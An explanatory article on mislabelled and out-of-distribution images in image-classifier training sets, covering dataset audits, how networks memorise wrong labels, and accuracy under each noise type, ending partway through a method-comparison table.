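# Mislabelled and out-of-distribution images in training sets: the harm to image classifiers and detection during training

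## What is mixed contamination, and how common is it?

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks that learn from a training set of thousands or millions of images, each labelled with its class. Checking every label by hand is slow and expensive. People who need a large training set therefore often start with images from search engines and online shops, which already come with text, and accept that some of the text will be wrong.

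A training set has mixed contamination when it contains two kinds of labelling error. Some images show one of the dataset's classes but carry the label of another, and others show something that belongs to none of the classes.

The classifier's arithmetic explains why a picture from outside the list is awkward. For each image the network computes one score per class, z_1 to z_C, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

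p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

Training compares these probabilities with the label y using the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed classes, with no class for "none of these". If a horse appears in a set of cats and dogs, the network therefore has to split the probability between cat and dog, and training pushes it towards whichever label the horse has.

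### Clean, mislabelled and foreign images

*EvidentialMix* (Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an image search. Suppose someone wants a classifier that separates wolves from dogs, searches for "wolf" and labels every result "wolf". Results that show wolves are clean samples, because their label is correct. Results that show dogs are in-distribution (ID) noise, because dog is one of the two classes and only the label is wrong. Results that show neither animal are out-of-distribution (OOD) noise, or foreign images for short.

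Many papers use the older names "closed-set noise" for ID noise and "open-set noise" for OOD noise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, introduced the open-set problem with a dataset of jasmine and cats that also contained a zoo map and a cartoon character. More recently, *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) calls a dataset open-set when it contains both kinds of noise, so the term's meaning varies between papers.

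Whether a picture is foreign to a dataset depends on the class list as much as on the picture. Sanchez, Guis and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Classification with Noisy Labels*, give the example of a chair, which is ID noise if it is labelled "table" in a furniture dataset but OOD noise if it is labelled "chihuahua" in a dataset of dog breeds. If the wolf-and-dog project adds "fox" to its classes, every fox in the "wolf" folder changes from OOD noise to ID noise.

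Someone who spots a dog labelled "wolf" can change the label and gain a good training image, but a zoo map can't be fixed this way because none of the classes fits it. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that methods that correct labels assume one of the classes is right, while methods that reduce the influence of every suspect image waste the mislabelled ones.

For the amounts, the clearest notation comes from Albert, Arazo and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise*. They write r_in for the share of ID noise and r_out for the share of OOD noise, both as fractions of the whole training set, which leaves 1 − r_in − r_out clean. Two other conventions are in use and they clash:

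- Sachdeva and colleagues write ρ for all the noise together and ω for the part of it that is ID. Hence r_in = ρω and r_out = ρ(1 − ω). Their setting of ρ = 0.6 and ω = 0.25 means r_in = 0.15 and r_out = 0.45.
- Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, write ρ for the OOD noise alone and ψ for the ID noise. Hence r_out = ρ and r_in = ψ.

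So "ρ = 0.6" leaves 40% of the images clean in the first convention. In the second, with ψ = 0.2, it leaves 20%.

The actual rate of ID noise in an experiment can be lower than the stated rate. Experimenters usually make ID noise by replacing a label with one drawn at random, and if the draw can return the true class, some of the replaced labels are still correct. With ten classes that happens a tenth of the time, so a nominal 20% of ID noise is really 18%. With a hundred classes the difference hardly matters.

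### What hand counts have found

In 2021 Albert and colleagues counted each kind of label noise by eye in mini-WebVision, a set of search results for 50 classes. They drew three random samples of about 2,000 images and checked each sample twice, first to find images whose label did not fit, then to decide whether the true class was another of the 50. On average 70.3% of the images were clean, 24.4% were OOD noise and 5.3% were ID noise, which is between four and five OOD images for every ID one.

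Foreign images made up 21.5% of one of the three samples and 28.7% of another, though chance alone would rarely produce a gap much above three points in samples of this size. The judging probably drifted, because it is a matter of opinion whether a drawing of a bird, or a bird that is a speck in a landscape, still counts as that bird. The finding that foreign images are more common than mislabelled ones is more reliable than the exact percentages, since they outnumber mislabelled images by more than three to one even in the sample with the most ID noise.

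A much larger check of the parent dataset is consistent with the overall error rate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, collected 2.4 million images by sending Google and Flickr 1,631 queries built from the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark. They then asked three crowd workers per image whether the label was right, for 200,000 of the images. At least two of the three agreed with the label for 66% of the images, and none did for about 20%. The results varied widely, with 199 of the 200 images fetched for "tractor" passing, compared with 24 of the 200 fetched for "lighter". Because the workers answered only yes or no, their answers cannot be used to separate ID from OOD noise.

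Foreign images dominate because a wrong search result can show almost anything on the web, and 50 classes cover very little of the web. Search engines match the words near a picture, and Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024) note in *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise* that those words may describe the picture badly. For example, the query "crane" returns both birds and building machines. ImageNet lists both, so Li and colleagues had to write separate queries to keep them apart. If it had listed only the bird, every machine would have been a foreign image.

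The same reasoning limits how far the mini-WebVision figures generalize. Its 50 classes include many birds, amphibians and sea creatures. A car labelled as a fish is OOD noise there, but it would often be ID noise in the full set of 1,000 classes, which includes vehicles. The full WebVision should therefore have a higher ratio of ID to OOD noise than its first 50 classes. Both later papers by Albert and colleagues cite the 2021 count when describing OOD noise as the dominant kind in web data, so that general claim relies heavily on about 6,000 images from a small part of one dataset.

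ID noise dominates in Clothing1M because its images come from a narrow pool. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, took a million pictures from online shops and used keywords in the sellers' text to sort them into 14 classes, such as hoodie, windbreaker and shawl. Sellers disagree about what to call a garment, and Sanchez and colleagues put the wrong labels at about 40%. Since nearly every picture shows clothing, a mislabelled one usually belongs to another of the 14 classes. Albert and colleagues (2022) say that Clothing1M contains only ID noise, but no one has shown this. The error model of Xiao and colleagues assumes that every picture belongs to one of the 14 classes, so it can't account for pictures of anything else, such as a handbag.

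Human checking also changes the mix of noise. ImageNet's images came from the web too, but people filtered them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators recheck all 50,000 images in its validation set, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Their counts imply that roughly 8.3% of the images show a different ImageNet class from the one on the label, and 3.8% show no ImageNet class at all. ID noise is therefore about twice as common as OOD noise, the reverse of mini-WebVision. Part of the reason is surely ImageNet's longer class list. Another part is probably that annotators can reject a zoo map more easily than they can tell a Saharan horned viper from a sidewinder, one of the mix-ups that Volkov and colleagues corrected. They make no claim about ImageNet's training set. They also found that a third of the images show more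 than one listed class, so "the true class" is a simplification even in a careful dataset.

Two other audits, from 2025 and 2026, also suggest that the mix of noise depends on where the images were collected. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,577 skin photographs from two online medical atlases, with 114 diagnoses as classes. Medical crowd workers and experts judged 4% of the images off-topic (an X-ray, a slide full of text, a fully clothed patient) and 32% of the labels wrong. An atlas of skin disease, like a clothes shop, is a narrow source of images. These categories don't quite match ID and OOD noise, because a photograph of a skin disease outside the 114 would be on-topic but still OOD. The 4% is therefore better read as a minimum for OOD noise.

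Contamination is very rare in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a set of 3.1 million images of objects photographed under controlled conditions. Inspectors looked at 63,936 of the images and found 25 with something unexpected in the frame, mostly natural debris such as a bit of dried fruit skin. They found no mix-ups between classes.

Audits of difficult test images find far higher error rates, but those rates should not be applied to ordinary data, because selecting for difficulty also picks up mislabelled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found no correct label for 32% of the images it could check in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images chosen for difficulty. None of these newer audits sorts a training set built from search results into the three kinds, so the 2021 count is still the one to use for that case.

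### The datasets that researchers test on

Experiments on mixed contamination keep returning to a handful of datasets, which differ mainly in how much anyone knows about the individual images.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Source of the noise | What is known about each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with inserted images | 50,000 | 10 or 100 | The experimenter | Which of the three kinds it is |
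| CNWL, mini-ImageNet version | 50,000 | 100 | Google image search | Whether the label is right |
| CNWL, Stanford Cars version | 8,144 | 196 | Google image search | Whether the label is right |
| mini-WebVision | 61,000 to 66,000 | 50 | Google image search | Nothing, outside the hand-checked samples |
| Clothing1M | 1,000,000 | 14 | Sellers' keywords | Nothing for most; people corrected about 72,000 labels |

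CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 32×32-pixel images with reliable labels. Wang and colleagues replaced some CIFAR-10 images with outside ones, keeping the labels and the number of images per class unchanged. The outside images came from CIFAR-100, street-number photographs and ImageNet32, which is ImageNet shrunk to the same size. They also tried CIFAR images damaged beyond recognition. Later work mostly uses CIFAR-100 with images from ImageNet32 or from Places365, a collection of scenes, and adds ID noise by changing labels at random. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) still uses this approach, inserting CIFAR-100 images into CIFAR-10.

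The great advantage of this design is that researchers know which images are clean, mislabelled or out-of-distribution. But the total stays at 50,000, so each bad sample replaces a good one, and at r_out = 0.6 and r_in = 0.2 only 10,000 clean images remain. A drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the harm from the noise and the loss of clean data. Some of the inserted images may also not be out-of-distribution. Wang and colleagues excluded images of CIFAR-10's own classes, but the 2021 paper by Albert and colleagues describes its ImageNet32 images only as randomly selected, and ImageNet and CIFAR-100 share subjects such as lions and wolves.

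The Controlled Noisy Web Labels (CNWL) set gives up some of that knowledge for realism. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) gathered Google results for the classes of two clean datasets, mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) and Stanford Cars (196 makes and models). Three to five workers judged each of 212,588 images, and a majority vote decided whether its label was correct. The team then replaced images in the clean sets with wrongly labelled web images at ten levels from 0% to 80%. This lets experimenters control the amount of web noise, which consists of errors made by a real search engine.

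The workers judged only whether each label was correct, so CNWL does not record which errors are ID and which are OOD. Jiang and colleagues describe the wrong images as coming from an open vocabulary outside the class list, and Albert and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, say that ID noise in the mini-ImageNet version is very limited. Researchers usually treat a CNWL noise level of 50% as r_out ≈ 0.5 and r_in ≈ 0. This is reasonable for mini-ImageNet but less obviously so for cars, since a search for one model year can easily return images of an adjacent year.

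mini-WebVision involves no insertion at all. *Instance Correction for Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2021) spells out the usual recipe: train on the Google images of the first 50 classes and test on ImageNet's validation images for the same 50. Not everyone follows it. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) uses all WebVision images for those classes, Flickr included, which makes 137,000, or about twice the usual number. Accuracy figures from the two versions do not compare.

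Researchers also use web-collected sets for fine-grained recognition, the task of telling closely related classes apart, as well as Food101-N, a set of 310,000 web pictures of 101 dishes. Sanchez and colleagues report that about 80% of the Food101-N labels are correct.

### Measuring accuracy and detection

These test beds all include clean test images, and the basic measure is the share that the trained classifier gets right. Papers on noisy labels usually report both best accuracy, from the epoch with the highest score, and last accuracy, from the final epoch. Jiang and colleagues call these peak and final accuracy. The two are nearly equal when the training data is clean, but a network trained on noisy data may do well early and then get worse as it memorises individual wrong labels. In the 2021 experiments by Albert and colleagues, plain training on CIFAR-100 with r_in = r_out = 0.2 gives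 a best accuracy of 63.7% and a last accuracy of 55.5%.

Best accuracy somewhat overstates how well a method would perform in practice. Finding the best epoch takes clean labelled images, which someone with only a noisy web collection does not have, and using the same images to choose the epoch and measure accuracy makes the result slightly too high. On mini-WebVision, Albert and colleagues avoid the second problem by choosing the epoch on WebVision's own validation images and testing on ImageNet's. Last accuracy does not require choosing an epoch, so it is a better guide to the result of a run with no clean labelled images to check against.

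Detection is measured differently, usually by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector scores each training image on, for example, how likely it is to be foreign. The AUROC is then the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image scores higher than a randomly chosen image of any other kind. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. With three kinds of sample there are three AUROCs, one for each kind against the rest, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another. On real errors, the AUROC can be close to chance. On the skin photographs, Gröger and colleagues measured 48.1% for Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, and 58.3% for the best method they tried.

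AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the target is, so it is easy to compare across datasets but also easy to misread. In mini-WebVision, 5.3% of the images are ID noise. If a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other images, then out of 1,000 images it flags about 48 that are ID noise and 95 that are not, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong. For this reason some papers, including a 2024 paper by Albert and colleagues, also report recall, meaning the share of clean images that the detector keeps and the share of noisy images that it catches.

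### How this differs from ordinary out-of-distribution detection

Most of the large literature on out-of-distribution detection addresses a different task, in which engineers train a classifier on clean images of known classes and want it to flag unfamiliar objects when in use. Albert and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that such detectors need a trusted dataset with no out-of-distribution images, and sometimes a second dataset of only out-of-distribution images for training. Someone who has only a folder of search results has neither dataset.

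The more fundamental difference is that the foreign images are in the training set, with labels. An ordinary detector relies on the network having low confidence on kinds of images it wasn't trained on. Here the network has trained on the zoo map in every epoch, and the loss has repeatedly pushed it to classify the map as "wolf" with more confidence. By the end of a long run, its confidence may be as high for the map as for any wolf.

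A compromise is to have people check a small random part of the training set, called a trusted subset, and use it to find errors in the rest. Checking costs little for images of wolves and dogs but much more for images of skin disease. Most methods designed for mixed contamination don't use a trusted subset. They have to distinguish correctly labelled, mislabelled and out-of-distribution images using only the noisy images and labels, before the network memorises the wrong labels.

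## How does a network memorise wrong labels?

A network memorises a wrong label when it learns to give that label to one particular image, using details that no other image shares. This lowers the training loss just as learning the features common to a class does, because the loss depends only on how well the prediction matches the label. However, networks tend to learn the patterns that many images share before they learn the exceptions, and most methods for finding bad samples during training depend on that delay.

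### The gradient of the loss

Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so the delay must come from the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes. With the softmax written out, the loss for an image with label y is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

Now differentiate with respect to the score z_c of some class c. The first term gives −1 if c is the labelled class and 0 if it isn't. The second gives exp(z_c) divided by the sum, which is p_c. Hence

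∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c

where y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all the others. The gradient is the prediction minus the label, and training moves each score the opposite way.

Suppose an image of a dog is labelled "wolf", and the network already predicts 90% dog and 10% wolf. The gradient is 0.9 for the dog score and −0.9 for the wolf score, so the next training step lowers the dog score and raises the wolf score. For a correctly labelled dog with the same prediction, the gradient is −0.1 and 0.1, which moves the scores in the right direction but only a ninth as strongly. As the network gets better at recognising dogs, the gradient from the mislabelled image grows.

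In the last layer, the score for class c is the product of the image's features h and a weight vector w_c, so the gradient for w_c is (p_c − y_c)h. Each training step therefore adds a little of the image's features to the weights of its labelled class and subtracts a little from the weights of every other class. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) derive the same form for the whole network in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, with h replaced by a matrix of the scores' derivatives with respect to the weights. The label appears in the gradient only in p − y, so a wrong label affects training only through that difference.

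Some features in a photograph of a wolf, such as the muzzle and the grey coat, are common to wolves, while others, such as a broken fence behind the animal, appear only in that photograph. Every wolf image in the training set changes the weights for the muzzle, but only one changes the weights for the fence. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a similar explanation for the delay in memorising noisy samples: early in training, their gradients are inconsistent and may cancel, while those from a class's shared pattern add up.

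### A worked example on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. With r_in = r_out = 0.2, out-of-distribution images replace 100 of the 500 wolf images. Of the 400 wolf images that remain, 300 keep their label and 100 get a wrong one. Those 100 are spread over the 99 other classes, so about one wolf is labelled "trout", one "tractor" and so on.

Before training, every class has a probability of about 0.01. Each of the 300 correctly labelled wolf images pushes the wolf score for wolf-like pictures up by 0.99, and each of the 100 mislabelled ones pushes it down by 0.01, for a total of +296. The trout score for the same pictures gets +0.99 from the single wolf labelled "trout" and −0.01 from each of the other 399, for a total of −3, so the first training step already lowers the score of the wrong label.

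Suppose the network could use only the wolf pattern and so had to give all 400 wolves the same probabilities. The loss would be lowest when those probabilities matched the shares of the labels, which are 75% wolf and about 0.25% for each other class. At that point the pushes on the wolf score balance, with 300 × 0.25 = 75 upwards and 100 × 0.75 = 75 downwards. The network classifies every wolf as a wolf, including the mislabelled ones. Its loss is about 0.3 on each clean wolf and 6.0 on each mislabelled one, and it can reduce these losses further only by using details of individual photographs. In a real network the two phases overlap, but memorisation becomes the main way to reduce the loss at roughly this point.

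If all 100 mislabelled wolves were assigned to one similar class, such as fox, there would be 300 wolf labels and 100 fox labels. The fox score would also rise from the first step, by 96 compared with 296 for wolf, and the shared prediction would settle at 75% wolf and 25% fox. Wolf would still be the more likely class overall, but fox could easily overtake it for some kinds of wolf image. If most of the wolves standing in snow happened to be labelled "fox", the network could learn early to classify wolves in snow as foxes, because those images would share a pattern of their own.

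Each label also covers about 100 foreign images, which have little in common. If the outside source includes accordions, for example, the experimenter has scattered them over the 100 labels, so looking like an accordion doesn't predict any label. The network has to fit each accordion separately, which uses some of its capacity. However, a foreign image may be easier to memorise than a mislabelled one, because a mislabelled image conflicts with the 300 correctly labelled images of its true class, and the training set has no correctly labelled accordions.

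Opposing pushes also balance in real networks. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label and recorded the gradients of a small convolutional network. In epochs 15 to 20, the mislabelled tenth produced about as large a gradient as the other nine tenths combined. The wolf arithmetic predicts this, since with 10% wrong labels the shared prediction settles at 90%, and 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity (−1 for exact opposites) below −0.75 for most of the time the network was fitting the wrong labels.

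### The founding experiments

A network trained in the ordinary way can memorise a whole dataset of random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.8% on the test images, which is about chance for ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels got about 86% on the test images. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for both, and fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

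When they also tried corrupting only part of the labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, while the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the noise increased. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), concludes only that a network's architecture alone can't explain why it generalises. In practice, a network of ordinary size has enough capacity to memorise all the wrong labels in a noisy training set, and given enough epochs it will probably do so.

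When Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels, the networks started to fit them sooner than they fitted real images with random labels. The researchers suggest this is because real images of one class resemble one another, which makes it harder to give them different labels. By the same logic, an out-of-distribution image that resembles nothing else in the training set should be easy to memorise, though random pixels are a poor substitute for real out-of-distribution images, such as a zoo map.

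In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the noise. Over the same period, the boundaries between classes became more intricate, and many more validation images lay so close to a boundary that an unnoticeable change to their pixels would change the predicted class.

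Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. But the network in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment still fitted about 90% of the random labels with dropout and other such restraints turned on.

### Why the order is not special to deep networks

Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained a 34-layer network on the data. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but it later predicted the wrong labels it had been given.

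They then proved that a plain linear classifier does the same. They modelled images as points in two clusters centred on v and −v, with some random labels and slightly fewer dimensions than points. At the start, p − y has a similar size for every point, so the correctly labelled majority dominates the gradient and moves the classifier towards v, the correct separating direction. The classifier then predicts the true class for more of the mislabelled points. As it improves, p − y shrinks for the clean points and grows for the mislabelled ones, until the mislabelled points dominate the gradient. By then the gradient is mostly at right angles to v, and the space has enough dimensions for the classifier to fit every wrong label using those directions.

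*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the result to a two-layer convolutional network, where each image consists of one patch that reveals the class and one patch of random noise. At the end of the first stage, the network classifies every image by its true class, so a loss threshold of log 2 (about 0.69) perfectly separates clean images from mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the noise patches come to determine the prediction for a fixed share of the mislabelled images. The paper also reports a test on real images of aeroplanes and automobiles with 20% of the labels flipped. In epochs 1 and 41, the pixels that mattered most to the prediction traced wings and car outlines, but by epochs 81 and 121 they were scattered over the background.

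Both proofs assume that the label errors are random and that every image belongs to one of the classes. They therefore cover the in-distribution (ID) noise that experimenters insert, but not images from outside the classes.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how much a network's predictions reveal about the noisy labels beyond what the true class already reveals. Across 89 runs on MNIST, this quantity rose on the training images as the network memorised their labels, but stayed near zero on held-out images with noisy labels freshly drawn in the same way. This is good evidence that fitting random errors is memorisation in the strict sense, because what the network learns from them does not carry over to other images.

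In another experiment, every training image had a wrong label, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. Images of a 3 carried the other nine labels in equal shares, so the gradient from their shared pattern trained the network to predict any digit except 3 for such images.

The second study, Liu and Lu's *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (2026), appears to contradict the usual order, as it found that networks fitted noisy labels before clean ones. Its main task was addition modulo 113, with the whole training set used in every update. Liu and Lu argue that when noisy samples are few, each one has a stronger individual influence on training. They also report the effect on MNIST with 5% noise. After one epoch, a network matched 10.9% of the noisy labels and 2.9% of the clean ones. After two epochs, it matched 6.5% of the noisy labels and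 46.3% of the clean ones.

The MNIST figures are weak evidence, because chance alone produces nearly the same numbers. If a network misclassifies 97.1% of the digits, and each wrong label is picked at random from the nine incorrect digits, the network will match 10.8% of the wrong labels (a ninth of 97.1%) without having memorised any. The same calculation for the second epoch gives 6.0%. Baygorrea and Gomes recommend correcting for this kind of chance agreement.

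The arithmetic result is harder to dismiss, but the task differs from classifying photographs. The network finds the rule for addition only long after it has fitted the training set, so at first it probably has to memorise the correct sums one by one too, and learns them no sooner than the wrong ones. Liu and Lu add that the effect weakens or may vanish when each update uses a small batch of images, as is usual in image classification.

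### What changes inside the network

*Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* examined which parts of an image a network uses once it has fitted a wrong label. The experiments used 100 ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels and took out-of-distribution images from the other 900. They included class activation maps, which are heat maps of the regions that raise the score of a given class. For a bridge labelled "dock", the map for "dock" left out the right-hand part of the bridge. For candles labelled "lobster", the map for "lobster" spread from the candles to the whole lamp. In each case the network relied less on the features that identify the object and more on whatever might help explain the label. These few examples were selected and all involve ID noise, so they illustrate the change but don't show how common it is.

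The same paper used linear probes to measure the damage to the features. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's output while the rest of the network stays fixed, and its accuracy indicates how useful that layer's features are. The network had four blocks of layers, and the probes had to recognise 25 new classes. In networks that had memorised the noise, whether ID or OOD, only the last block's features had got worse, except with 80% uniform noise, which damaged the features of all four blocks. At that level only a fifth of the training images are clean, so some of the damage may come from having so little to learn from.

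*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) fits this finding. Networks trained first on random labels and then on a new task sometimes did better than networks trained from scratch and sometimes worse. The paper attributes the worse results to later layers that had become too specialised.

Experiments by Maini and colleagues suggest that networks spread memorised wrong labels across many layers rather than storing them in the last few. They took a network that had memorised its mislabelled images, reset one layer, and retrained that layer on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave almost all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the information must have survived elsewhere. They also searched for the units that mattered most and found them scattered over many layers. Changing the prediction for a memorised image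 took about a third as many units as for a clean one.

The two results are compatible because probes measure where the features become less useful for other tasks, while resetting a layer tests whether the network needs that layer to reproduce a wrong label. A few units in many layers could store the wrong labels while most of the early features remain useful for other tasks.

If so, a network that has memorised noise should be partly repairable. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tried such a repair without any clean labels. For each label, they found the main direction of the last-layer features across all training images with that label, then replaced the network's final-layer weights with these directions. The main direction mostly reflects what the images share, so scattered errors have little effect on it.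 In most of their networks, the repair immediately improved test accuracy late in training. However, it often made ResNet-18 worse on CIFAR-10, especially at lower noise levels. This limits the method's usefulness, because ResNet-18 was the most modern design they tested and is close to the networks in many noisy-label papers.

### Tracking memorisation without clean labels

Most of these experiments needed the true labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) did without them. They found that a network that has already memorised many wrong labels learns new ones quickly. They trained one network on clean CIFAR-10 labels and another of the same architecture with 50% label noise, then trained each on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The noisy network learned the wrong label after 2 steps and the clean one after 99.

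Their measure, susceptibility, turns this into a routine check. Before training, set aside one small batch of images and give them random labels. After each epoch, take a single trial step on this batch, record how far its loss falls, and then discard the step so that the real training is unaffected. Susceptibility is the average fall so far:

ζ(t) = (1/t) Σ [Φ(W_τ) − Φ(W′_τ)], summed over epochs τ = 1 to t

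Here Φ is the loss on the randomly labelled batch, W_τ the weights after epoch τ, and W′_τ the weights after the trial step. A high value means the network easily fits arbitrary labels.

Across many architectures trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of wrong labels that the network had fitted. Forouzesh and colleagues used susceptibility to select trained networks, keeping those with low susceptibility and high training accuracy. These networks averaged 76.2% on clean test images, only slightly below the 77.9% achieved by selecting with the true labels, and the method needs no trusted subset. But because susceptibility is a single number for the whole network, it can indicate that memorisation is under way but can't identify which images are mislabelled.

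### Wrong labels that need no memorising

Nearly all of this evidence comes from random errors, but human labelling errors aren't random. Someone who labels a deer "horse" was probably looking at a deer that resembles a horse, and may well mislabel the next similar deer too. A network can learn such a mistake as a pattern, as in the wolf example when most of the snowy wolves have the wrong label.

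Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, looked for this in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that crowd workers relabelled. In the label set the paper used, 17% to 18% of the labels are wrong. Earlier work had found that networks trained on these labels can score up to 6% lower than networks trained on labels with random errors, even when the random errors confuse each pair of classes as often as the human errors do.

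To separate learning from memorising, they used a leave-one-out definition. The memorisation of image i is

mem(i) = P(network predicts y_i after training with image i) − P(network predicts y_i after training without it)

A label's memorisation score is near 1 if the network predicts that label only when it has trained on the image. Computing the score exactly would require retraining the network for every image, so Lim and colleagues trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of the images under study, and compared the results.

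In the first result, the random errors included more low scores than the human errors did. This does not show that networks memorise human errors more, because a low score can mean two opposite things. Many of the random errors scored low because the networks failed to predict the wrong label even after training on it. The human errors included many more cases in which both probabilities were above 0.6, meaning that the networks gave an image its wrong label even without having seen it. They had learned the mistake from similar images. These errors tended to form tight groups within the correct class, such as a cluster of deer that workers had often labelled "horse". Some of these animals may be moose, which would make them OOD noise.

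The objection is therefore correct for some human errors, and it weakens the early-learning argument for them. A network can learn a mistake as a shared pattern in the early phase, when its predictions are supposed to be trustworthy, and the loss on those images will be low. When Lim and colleagues inserted errors in whole clusters of similar CIFAR-10 images, at a noise rate of 35%, accuracy was 4.5 to 9 points lower for every training method they tried than when the errors were near the boundaries between classes.

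They did not study web searches, but search engines probably produce such clusters too. The construction cranes in a folder of "crane" images look alike, so a network can learn from some of them that a steel boom means "crane" and apply that to the rest. It would then have memorised none of them, and a detection method that relies on signs of memorisation would classify them as correctly labelled.

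## How much damage does each kind of noise do?

With ordinary training, mislabelled images do more harm than the same number of out-of-distribution images. With methods that replace suspect labels, out-of-distribution images often do more harm, because they have no correct label to recover. The harm also depends on where the out-of-distribution images come from and how many clean images the noise has replaced in the training set.

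### Ordinary training on CIFAR-100

In their 2021 paper, Albert and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on four noisy versions of CIFAR-100, using plain cross-entropy loss and no protection against errors. The out-of-distribution images came from ImageNet32.

| r_out | r_in | Clean images left | Best accuracy (%) | Last accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 30,000 | 63.7 | 55.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 20,000 | 58.9 | 44.3 |
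| 0.6 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 46.0 | 26.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 10,000 | 41.4 | 18.5 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both leave 10,000 clean images and 40,000 bad ones. They differ only in 10,000 images, which are out-of-distribution in one row and mislabelled in the other. Best accuracy is 4.6 points lower and last accuracy 7.6 points lower when those images are mislabelled.

The wolf example suggests why. At r_out = 0.6 and r_in = 0.2, 200 of the 500 original wolf images remain, and half of those have the right label. At r_out = r_in = 0.4, 300 remain, but only a third have the right label. Foreign images don't change these shares, because they aren't wolves. A network that used only the shared pattern would still classify wolves correctly in both cases, but one that is memorising relies on smaller and smaller groups of similar images. In a group of six similar wolves, the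 chance that none has the right label is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, in the first case and (2/3)⁶, or 8.8%, in the second. A new wolf that resembles a group with no right labels will probably be misclassified.

The gap between best and last accuracy also grows with the noise, from 8 points in the first row to 23 in the last, so best accuracy increasingly understates the damage.

For comparison, *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* reports 74.6% accuracy for plain training on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 with the same type of network. This is only a rough reference, because training settings greatly affect accuracy, which makes comparisons within one paper much safer than comparisons between papers. In that paper, 20% ID noise alone reduced the best accuracy to 59.2%, below the 63.7% that Albert and colleagues got with twice as much noise in total.

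### Why the order depends on the method

Sachdeva and colleagues tested how the type of noise matters when its total amount stays fixed. They corrupted 30% or 60% of CIFAR-10 and varied the mix from all OOD noise to all ID noise in five steps. They compared four methods:

- ILON, the open-set method of Wang and colleagues, gives less weight to images that look like outliers.
- RoG builds extra classifiers on the features from several layers of a trained network.
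- DivideMix discards the labels of high-loss images and trains on pseudo-labels instead.
- EvidentialMix, their own method, does the same for images it judges to be mislabelled but leaves out those it judges to be foreign.

These are the results with 60% noise and foreign images from ImageNet32, as best/last accuracy in percent:

| Method | All noise OOD | Half and half | All noise ID |
|---|---|---|---|
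| ILON | 87.7 / 85.5 | 81.2 / 58.9 | 77.3 / 46.5 |
| RoG | 87.8 / 85.9 | 84.5 / 70.3 | 82.9 / 59.8 |
| DivideMix | 92.5 / 92.5 | 93.2 / 92.8 | 94.7 / 94.6 |
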